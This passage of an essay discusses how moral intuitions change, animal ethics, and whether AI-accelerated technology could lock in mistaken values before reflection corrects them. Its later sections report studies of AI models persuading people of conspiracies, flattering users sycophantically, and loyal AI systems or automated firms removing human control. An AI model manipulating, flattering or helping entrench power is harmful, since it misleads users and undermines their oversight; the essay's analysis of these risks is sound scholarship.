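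This is the strongest conclusion about present intuitions that the decline of past prejudices supports, because it does not depend on why they declined. Williams needs only the premises that earlier societies were confident and badly wrong, and that present societies are in much the same position. One could object that women, the poor and racial minorities can now vote and publish. That is a good reason to expect fewer undiscovered wrongs against human adults, but not against animals.

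Williams's second argument concerns the number of ways to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95% sure, about each of 15 practices, that it is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the probability that all of them are right is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so it is more likely than not that at least one of the practices is catastrophic.

The result depends on how the possible errors are related. Some exclude each other. For example, a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded each other, the probability that one of them was real would be 15 × 5%, or 75%. But if the judgements all relied on the same way of thinking, and were all right or all wrong together, the probability would be only 5%. Williams thinks a full list would have far more than 15 items, some with a probability much higher than 5%, so his conclusion can hold even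 if the errors overlap a good deal.

One of his possible catastrophes is the slaughter of about a hundred million pigs a year by Americans. If a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people every year. How conscious pigs are may be a question for science, but whether wrongness is proportional to consciousness is a question about value, and if the answer is yes, many people would have to revise an intuition.

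Neither argument shows what the mistake is. A person who accepts the calculation should expect an error somewhere on the list, but she can remain 95% sure of each item. She also does not know which way to correct an error, since the country may be fighting too many foreign wars or, if it has a duty to rescue people from tyrants, too few. Williams recommends faster intellectual progress and a society flexible enough to act on what it learns, and he would accept sacrifices on the scale of a war to get them. Unlike his two arguments, this recommendation requires that people can find their moral errors by inquiry.

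### Animals since 1975

Attitudes toward animals are an ongoing test of the model. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argued that an animal's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a human. He compared the contrary view, which he called speciesism, to racism and sexism. Millions of people have since encountered the argument in some form, even though animals cannot make it themselves.

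Americans have become less accepting of medical testing on animals, while their views on wearing fur have been fairly stable. According to Gallup, almost two thirds considered such testing morally acceptable in 2001, and The Washington Times (2026) gives the latest figure as 45%. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 57% still found wearing fur acceptable in May 2026.

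If Singer's argument had caused the change, opposition to fur would probably have grown at least as much, because a coat is a much weaker reason to hurt an animal than a new medicine. Americans may have turned against animal testing partly for other reasons, such as distrust of drug companies or a change in factual belief, if they think computer models now work as well.

Plant Based News' *Most Brits Are Opposed To Bloodsports, Animal Testing, Fur, And Factory Farming* describes a 2026 survey of 2,000 people in Britain by the Vegan Society, a campaign group. The survey found that 65% considered factory farming unacceptable and 82% ate meat, so at least 47% did both. Some of them may buy only free-range meat, but many evidently do not, since about 85% of British livestock live on factory farms. The Vegan Society also found that 85% of British adults call themselves animal lovers.

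In the same survey, only 23% objected to organic animal farming. Most respondents apparently extended a principle they already held, that cruelty is wrong, to farm animals, but they still thought people may kill animals for food. This resembles the position of Britons who opposed slavery but still believed in racial inferiority. The farming questions were new in 2026, so the survey cannot show whether opinion on farming had changed. Answers to other questions had changed little since 2024. Opposition to greyhound racing rose from 55% to 60%, and opposition to fur fell from 71% to 70%.

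Behaviour has moved the other way. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that meat consumption has risen greatly and that factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, killed more than 70 billion land animals in 2025. Half a century of argument has not stopped factory farming from growing. The increase does not mean that people care less about animals than they used to, because the world's population has doubled since 1975 and many families who once could not afford meat now can.

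Fifty years may be too short a test, since Swiss women got the vote more than a century after Harriet Taylor Mill argued for women's suffrage. But Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer, so the argument is more than two centuries old. Most Britons could also condemn slavery with very little sacrifice, whereas most people who condemn factory farming would have to change what they eat.

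Dickens points out that people who support animal welfare and eat factory-farmed meat could become consistent by giving up their concern for animals, though he thinks this is unlikely. Cheap substitutes for meat may also arrive first, and people may condemn factory farming once they can do so without giving anything up. The animals would be better off, but it would be unclear whether reflection had revised anyone's intuitions.

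### Would reflection lead everyone to the same values?

Moorhouse and MacAskill set a much higher standard than the argument from past prejudices does, asking whether most people with power will come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. They argue that past progress is weak evidence that this will happen. Modern people naturally approve of the values that shaped them. Liberal values may also have spread by historical accident, because they suit industrial economies, or because trading countries have reasons to conform. None of these causes would reliably produce further progress in a very different world.

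Pressure alone can produce agreement. In 1890, after years of US government pressure to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes the related point that a defence of moral realism needs a real history of how agreement came about, not just a trend towards it.

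Moorhouse and MacAskill are also not much reassured by how widely people already agree. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences can both support a new hospital. They would disagree if technology let them design a life from scratch, since the first might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot must be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. The comparison illustrates their conclusion but doesn't support it, because walkers who follow the same signposts will end up in the same place.

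Their main argument is about whether such signposts exist. They first suppose that moral realism is true, in which case reflection may lead people towards the same beliefs, but nothing guarantees that the truth is close to what anyone wants. If moral beliefs motivate people by their nature, people may avoid learning a truth that would require them to give up a great deal, as some avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. If moral beliefs do not motivate by themselves, people may learn the truth and ignore it, as some accept that duty and still keep their money.

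If subjectivism is true, what is good depends on people's attitudes. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if the speaker prefers it. Preferences differ, so nobody should expect the world to converge on hers. On a subtler version, the good is what a person would prefer after ideal reflection. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even two people who both ended up caring only about pleasure would agree. The two would still have to decide which of countless possible experiences were best, and on this view there is no independent fact to settle it.

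Dickens is more hopeful, because he thinks most moral disagreement comes from ignorance of facts that people could discover. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that much of it does, and that advanced AI could help people correct factual and logical mistakes, but they expect more disagreement to remain afterwards than he does. The decline of racism can't settle this, because false beliefs and basic judgements were so mixed up in it.

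Even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, reflection can still improve people's values. A society that abolished factory farming would have made moral progress even if it never agreed about population ethics. A contributor to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse answered questions, compared society to a ship in uncharted waters and proposed improving the ship so that it reliably moves towards better regions, rather than steering for one small island. Moorhouse wrote in the same thread that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be wildly better than the present. Under subjectivism, two people can also both correct their values by their own standards and end up disagreeing more than before.

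### When should an intuition give way?

Singer gives intuitions little authority and reflective equilibrium gives them more, but both allow reflection to overrule some of them. For example, people give more readily to one identified child than to a large group. Dickens imagines that Alice can either help one child she knows about or, for the same money, help that child and several others without learning who any of them are. She would surely help them all, which gives her a reason to distrust her preference for the identified child.

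The model is harder to extend to intuitions about population size. Most people think that a small population of very happy people is better than an enormous one whose lives are barely worth living, even if the enormous one contains more happiness in total. Dickens attributes this to scope insensitivity, the failure to feel the difference between large numbers. If that were the whole explanation, the intuition should disappear when the numbers are easy to imagine. Someone who still prefers ten very happy lives to two hundred barely good ones is not confused by large numbers, and she can reasonably treat her judgement as evidence against ranking populations by total happiness.

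Hanson offers a compromise in *Intuitions Have Context*, on Overcoming Bias. He thinks moral intuitions are often reliable in the circumstances that formed them but not far outside them. In a world where people copied their minds every few minutes, erasing one copy might be no worse than stepping on someone's toes. This is a reason to be cautious about intuitions that compare populations of many billions, since nobody has ever had to choose between them. Hanson also applies the idea to slavery, arguing that ancient victors who feared revenge had to kill or enslave the people they defeated, and that slavery was the more humane choice. At best, this argument excuses enslaving captured soldiers, but not their children or people whom traders bought.

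Philosophers sometimes try to settle such disputes by asking what a person would think after ideal reflection, with all the facts and unlimited time. But there are many ways to idealise someone, and two idealised versions of the same person could know the same facts and give her opposite advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that she must decide how much weight to give her first intuitions, how much to value simplicity, and how far from her present values she is willing to go. The order in which she considers cases might also matter, as it did for people who judged trolley problems.

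She might also refuse to take the advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a man who is choosing a birthday present for his partner and suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he would no longer think his partner's interests more important than a stranger's. Few people would cancel the present. They may be right not to, because the conclusion could be a sign that the reflection had gone wrong. But a planter in 1850 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss a more reflective self who wanted to free his slaves.

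The planter's intuition was suspect because it served his interests, he defended it with false claims, and the people it ranked lowest rejected it. His certainty was not itself a reason for suspicion. The intuition that suffering is bad has none of these faults, so the history of racism gives little reason to doubt it. The intuition that animals hardly matter serves the interests of people who eat them, and some of its defences rely on doubtful claims about what animals feel. The view that nobody has a duty to create happy people also suits those who hold it, since it spares them a burden. But it need not rest on a factual error, and the people who might have been created do not exist to accept or reject it.

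## Is moral change fast enough for transformative technology?

Suppose some present intuition, perhaps about animals, is as mistaken as racial ranking was, and reflection will eventually correct it. If a new technology makes the mistake permanent first, the correction will come too late. The table shows how long four past changes took, each in one country or empire, counting from both an early and a late starting point.

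| Change | Early start | Late start | Major law or ruling | Majority acceptance | Years to law | Years to majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of slavery, British Empire | 1688, Quaker protest in Pennsylvania | 1787, abolition society in London | 1833 | no polls | 145 or 46 | unknown |
| Votes for women, Switzerland | 1851, Harriet Taylor Mill's essay | 1909, national suffrage association | 1971 | 1971 | 120 or 62 | 120 or 62 |
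| Interracial marriage, United States | 1831, abolitionists attack the ban in Massachusetts | 1948, California's highest court strikes down the state's ban | 1967 | 1997 | 136 or 19 | 166 or 49 |
| Same-sex marriage, United States | 1970, a couple in Minnesota apply for a licence | 1993, Hawaii's highest court casts doubt on the state's ban | 2015 | 2011 | 45 or 22 | 41 or 18 |

The majority dates come from a referendum among Swiss men and from Gallup's polls on marriage. The choice of starting date makes a large difference: interracial marriage took either 136 years or 19 to become legal throughout the United States, depending on when the count begins. Late starting dates make change look quick, partly because historians choose them knowing the outcome. The Hawaii ruling, for example, is famous because the campaign that followed it won. Early dates make change look slow, since hardly anyone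 outside Pennsylvania heard of the Quakers' protest in 1688. Still, the early dates are the better guide to how long a society takes to correct an error after somebody points it out, while the late ones suggest how long an organised campaign needs.

First victories often came sooner. Massachusetts repealed its ban on interracial marriage in 1843, and Parliament banned British slave trading 20 years after campaigners founded the London society. But Mauritania did not abolish slavery until 1981. The table also leaves out campaigns that have not succeeded, so it makes moral change look faster than it is. More than two centuries ago, Bentham asked whether animals can suffer, and the campaign to improve their treatment is still unfinished.

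Same-sex marriage won majority acceptance fastest, and unusually many adults seem to have changed their minds about it. When change depends on younger generations replacing older ones, as it mostly did for gender roles, even a very good argument cannot speed it up much.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress within ten years, unless countries agree to slow it down. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. The intellectual work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, but it adds little to total research effort while AI cannot do what researchers do. Once it can, the total will grow at roughly AI's rate, and new technology will follow. The ten years would begin soon after.

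To show what this would be like, they imagine squeezing the century after 1925 into a decade. In that decade, the United States drops an atomic bomb three months after starting to develop one, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who helped to negotiate the end of the real crisis, wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

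Their list of the century's developments includes feminism, decolonisation and animal rights as well as jet aircraft, but they do not expect everything to speed up equally. People would still think and talk at their usual speed, so for them it would be much as if technology had kept its old pace and they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020 American regulators met to consider a Covid vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results, possibly because the law required them to give 15 days' notice.

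Generational replacement at 0.8 points a year, the rate in the earlier example, would move average opinion by only 8 points in a decade that brought a century's worth of technological progress.

People disagree about how close AI is to causing this. The nonprofit METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. By comparison, American approval of interracial marriage rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year between 1958 and 2021. The two rates are in different units, so the comparison is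 only rough.

AI has improved less at tasks that require judgement than at tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can improve a model's mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they can't check moral arguments this way. If this difference lasts, AI will speed up engineering more than ethics.

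METR also spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. METR's main estimate, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can hardly check these numbers.

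Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than in tests. The data also suggest that the length of the tasks it could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied.

A doubling of progress at one AI company is much less than a tenfold acceleration of all technology. But if technology as a whole doubled its pace, a century of progress at the current rate would arrive in fifty years, which is about how long interracial marriage took to win majority approval after the California ruling.

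### When a mistake becomes permanent

Swiss voters rejected women's suffrage in federal elections in 1959 and accepted it in 1971. Women who died in between never got to vote in a federal election, and slow moral change always has victims like them. But voters could still reverse the 1959 decision. Slow moral change harms all later generations only if people make decisions in the meantime that their descendants cannot reverse.

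Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and is very hard to change. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describes it as the point when the values that control actions stop changing. Lock-in need not be bad, since few people would object if the rejection of human sacrifice became permanent. The danger is that a society would also make its mistaken values permanent, because it cannot tell which ones they are.

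People have tried to make their values permanent before. The Confederate constitution of 1861 barred its congress from passing any law that impaired the right to own slaves. Enforcing that clause depended on the Confederate army, which lost the war four years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that advanced AI could make such commitments much easier to enforce.

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey. If AI systems trained for loyalty took over those jobs, he would need far fewer human supporters, and automated surveillance could identify dissenters before they found each other. A ruler with such tools could have silenced the small Quaker minority that first objected to slavery.

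AI systems also need not age. A regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and continually replace its workforce with fresh copies. This would remove the influence of cohort replacement, so the regime's opponents could no longer wait for the old guard to retire or die.

Technology could also make human generations more alike. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advances in neuroscience might let a religious believer make his faith almost impossible to lose and then do the same to his children. Younger generations became less racist than their parents because they did not simply copy their parents' views, and this technology could remove such differences between generations.

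Other mechanisms would remove pressure from outside. Britain used warships and diplomacy to make other countries give up the slave trade. Under a single world government, there would be no foreign power to apply such pressure. Two governments might also build machines to enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it. The first group to settle a star system might be able to defend it indefinitely, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances.

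OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's personal views, describes companies whose AI systems do research, negotiate and invest better than people can. If human managers only slow such a company down, competition will push it to do without them. When this happens throughout the economy, people may lose the power to change course without anyone having intended it or voted for it.

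Most of these mechanisms are still speculative, and some depend on AI systems remaining loyal for centuries, which no developer knows how to guarantee. But imperfect lock-in can still matter. Suppose each generation has a 20% chance of correcting a moral mistake. The chance that the mistake survives ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If new technology cuts each generation's chance of correction to 1%, the chance that the mistake survives ten generations rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

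The stakes therefore go beyond human survival. A civilisation might survive for millions of years with something like slavery at its centre. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against treating existential risk reduction as the overwhelming priority, partly because people can also influence how values, institutions and the distribution of power become locked in.

### Should moral understanding come first?

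Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks the underlying problem is that technology advances faster than moral and philosophical understanding. He worries more about AI than about a technology that would make people smarter, because smarter people would probably be better moral philosophers as well as better engineers. He argues that AI researchers have some responsibility for the imbalance their work creates.

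Factory farming fits his account, since the industry grew much faster than acceptance of the old argument that animal suffering matters. But technology advanced faster than ethics long before AI, so the remedy might lie mainly in politics or education rather than AI research. The history of slavery also suggests that better philosophy would not be enough, since Britons who already disapproved of the slave trade needed a reason to act more than they needed another moral insight.

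The most ambitious proposal for closing the gap is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), have both defended. Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself, then spend as long as it needed settling moral questions and considering what to do with the future, and only then do anything irreversible, such as colonizing other galaxies.

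Estimates of how long the long reflection would take have shrunk. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) quotes MacAskill suggesting in 2018 that ten billion people might debate for 10,000 years. By 2026, some people in the field thought weeks or months might be enough, with AI doing much of the thinking.

Even a short delay would have to restrain every government and company that could gain by acting first. Hanson has objected that a long delay would require something close to a world government. Many small changes in how people live add up within a few decades to changes that nobody can realistically reverse, so a ban on irreversible change would have to control much of ordinary life. Defenders can answer that they want to prevent only a few exceptional decisions, but they would then have to say who judges which decisions qualify.

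Hanson also worries about conformity. If everyone joins the same conversation for centuries, people who want to be respected will learn to say what others say, and their eventual agreement will be poor evidence that they found the truth. Abolitionism began among the Quakers, a small sect with unusual views, who might have given it up if they had been part of a worldwide discussion that rewarded consensus.

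Dai sees another danger in delaying advanced AI. During China's Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, young people denounced teachers and parents in the name of a purer morality. If something similar happened during the delay, the zealots might build advanced AI at once to make their values permanent. Past upheavals of this kind have usually faded, but new technology could let the next one last.

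The same worry applies to any proposal to make moral change faster, because the faster views change, the more the result depends on when somebody locks them in. American opinion on immigration swung sharply and then swung back within five years, so a permanent institution based on one year's opinion would have preserved a short-lived view.

For this reason, some writers care less about speed than about keeping choices open. MacAskill calls this goal viatopia. The forum post *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes it as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal future. People don't have to agree beforehand on what that future is.

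*Better Futures* proposes, among other measures, making commitments explicitly temporary. The US Constitution of 1787, for example, barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and nobody could amend that clause in the meantime. Congress banned the imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. Had the clause been permanent, opponents of the trade would have had to overturn the Constitution first. The expiry date did not end slavery itself, which the Constitution protected in other ways.

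MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose spreading data centres and the production of advanced chips across several democratic countries, so that no single group can use AI to take control. They think some agreements to share power must be made early, since a country that is already far ahead has little reason to sign one. They also want people to start designing laws on the rights of digital minds now. Owners of such minds would profit from keeping them as property and could train them to deny having feelings, which would make a later campaign for their rights very difficult.

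MacAskill goes further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he recommends slowing AI's acceleration. He doubts that institutions could speed up to match it. When the interviewer suggests that Congress could sit around the clock with members working in shifts, MacAskill calls the idea interesting but expects it to fall far short of what is needed. He also expects governments to adopt AI advice more slowly than companies because of rules on procurement and data privacy.

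The next generation can use open institutions to undo a good reform, as Napoleon did when he restored slavery. A supporter of equality might therefore want to lock in equal rights while she can. Her choice depends on how much she trusts later reflection and how sure she is of the value she would lock in. Permanent protection against enslavement seems worth the risk of being wrong, but a permanent answer to whether people have a duty to create happy children does not, because nobody knows that answer with similar confidence.

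### Could AI speed up reflection?

Torges distinguishes two senses of "reflection". Learning is coming to hold more accurate beliefs, and AI could make it enormously faster. Becoming is changing what one values, which he thinks happens only through experience and practice, on the timescale of a human life. A superintelligent adviser might tell a man who wants revenge that a wiser version of himself would not want it. The man would still want revenge, because he would not have gone through the experience and practice that change a person's values.

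The distinction resembles the one between an employer who learned that Black applicants could do arithmetic and an employer who came to care equally about Black families. If prejudice declined mostly because people learned facts, as the first employer did, AI could have made much of that decline happen sooner. But Torges gives no strong evidence for his timescale, and some parents probably changed their views of gay people within months of learning that their own child was gay. Those cases do support his point about experience, since a chatbot cannot provide the experience of having a gay child.

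People could also let AI systems decide for them, as they already defer to doctors. Torges thinks this might happen quickly once AI advice had repeatedly proved right. Deferring would change what people did without changing their intuitions. They would still have to choose between trusting a system that followed their present values and one that followed the values they might reach after more thought.

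Conversation is a more modest use of AI. Phelps-Roper left her church after years of debate with patient strangers, and a chatbot can keep debating for as long as someone wants. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, reports the best-known experiment. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that confidence in the theories fell by an average of about 20% (from 80 out of 100 to 64, for example), and that the effect lasted for a couple of months.

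This is a larger and more lasting effect than most experiments with moral arguments have found. But whether the moon landings were fake is a question of fact, so the result is evidence about how people learn facts. The same researchers later tested conversations about antisemitic conspiracy theories, a subject closer to prejudice. Belief in the theories fell by about a sixth, and people who had started with a low opinion of Jews came to view them somewhat more favorably. Here too, the chatbot corrected factual claims. This may have reduced hostility by removing an excuse for it, but the experiment does not show that the same approach would work on people whose hostility doesn't depend on such beliefs.

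Political opinions, which mix facts and values, seem to revert more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A month after a conversation, 36% to 42% of its effect on their opinions remained.

That figure can go into the earlier formula for repeated discussions, in which total movement approaches *s* / (1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.4 and people have one conversation a month, their total movement is limited to about 1.7 times the effect of the first conversation. If they talk every week and the effect fades at a steady rate, *r* rises to about 0.81 and the limit to about five times. The influence of chatbots might therefore depend more on how many conversations people can have with them than on how persuasive each one is.

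### Persuasion without reflection

People sometimes change their minds without reflecting. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed this with trolley problems in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then gave each participant one of these answers. People's judgements tended to follow the advice, whichever side it took, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said afterwards that they would have reached the same judgement without the advice.

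If people were weighing the reasons well, good arguments should move them more than bad ones. Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues tested something close to this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They had a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and it was about equally persuasive either way. When they told it to use only accurate information, it became much less persuasive in arguing for the conspiracy.

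That rule would have helped against some old prejudices, but it gives the better side an advantage only where the dispute depends on facts. A chatbot restricted to accurate claims could not have told planters that Black people were unable to live in freedom. It could still have repeated Thornwell's argument about the Golden Rule, whose flaw was a moral assumption.

The owner of a persuasive AI system also decides what it argues for. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve reasoning overall, but they warn that it could give anyone something like an army of skilled lobbyists. People might respond by distrusting every argument they cannot immediately answer. This would protect them from manipulation, but it would also lead them to dismiss sound moral arguments like those Thomas Clarkson made against the slave trade.

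AI may slow moral change even if nobody uses it to manipulate anyone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a model learns common beliefs from human writing and repeats them to its users. The users grow more confident in those beliefs and write more text expressing them, which developers use to train the next model. Over many rounds, rare opinions could disappear and false ones could become fixed. The loop appeared in simulations, and records of real ChatGPT conversations showed sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out.

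The simulations show that the loop is possible. The records are weaker evidence, because a new version may attract different users or encourage them to use it for different tasks. The range of ideas in conversations could also narrow without the range of moral views narrowing. Still, it is easy to imagine the loop working in the past. A model trained on everything printed in the American South by 1850 would have learned from far more writing by slaveholders than by slaves. It might have advised a doubtful planter to treat his slaves kindly, and the advice would have seemed humane to nearly everyone he knew.

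A user can ask a chatbot for the best case against her own opinion, which few libraries could once have supplied, but she may not ask. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so a company that builds what its customers prefer may build a model that is bad at helping them reflect. The strangers who helped change Phelps-Roper's mind, by contrast, patiently disagreed with her.
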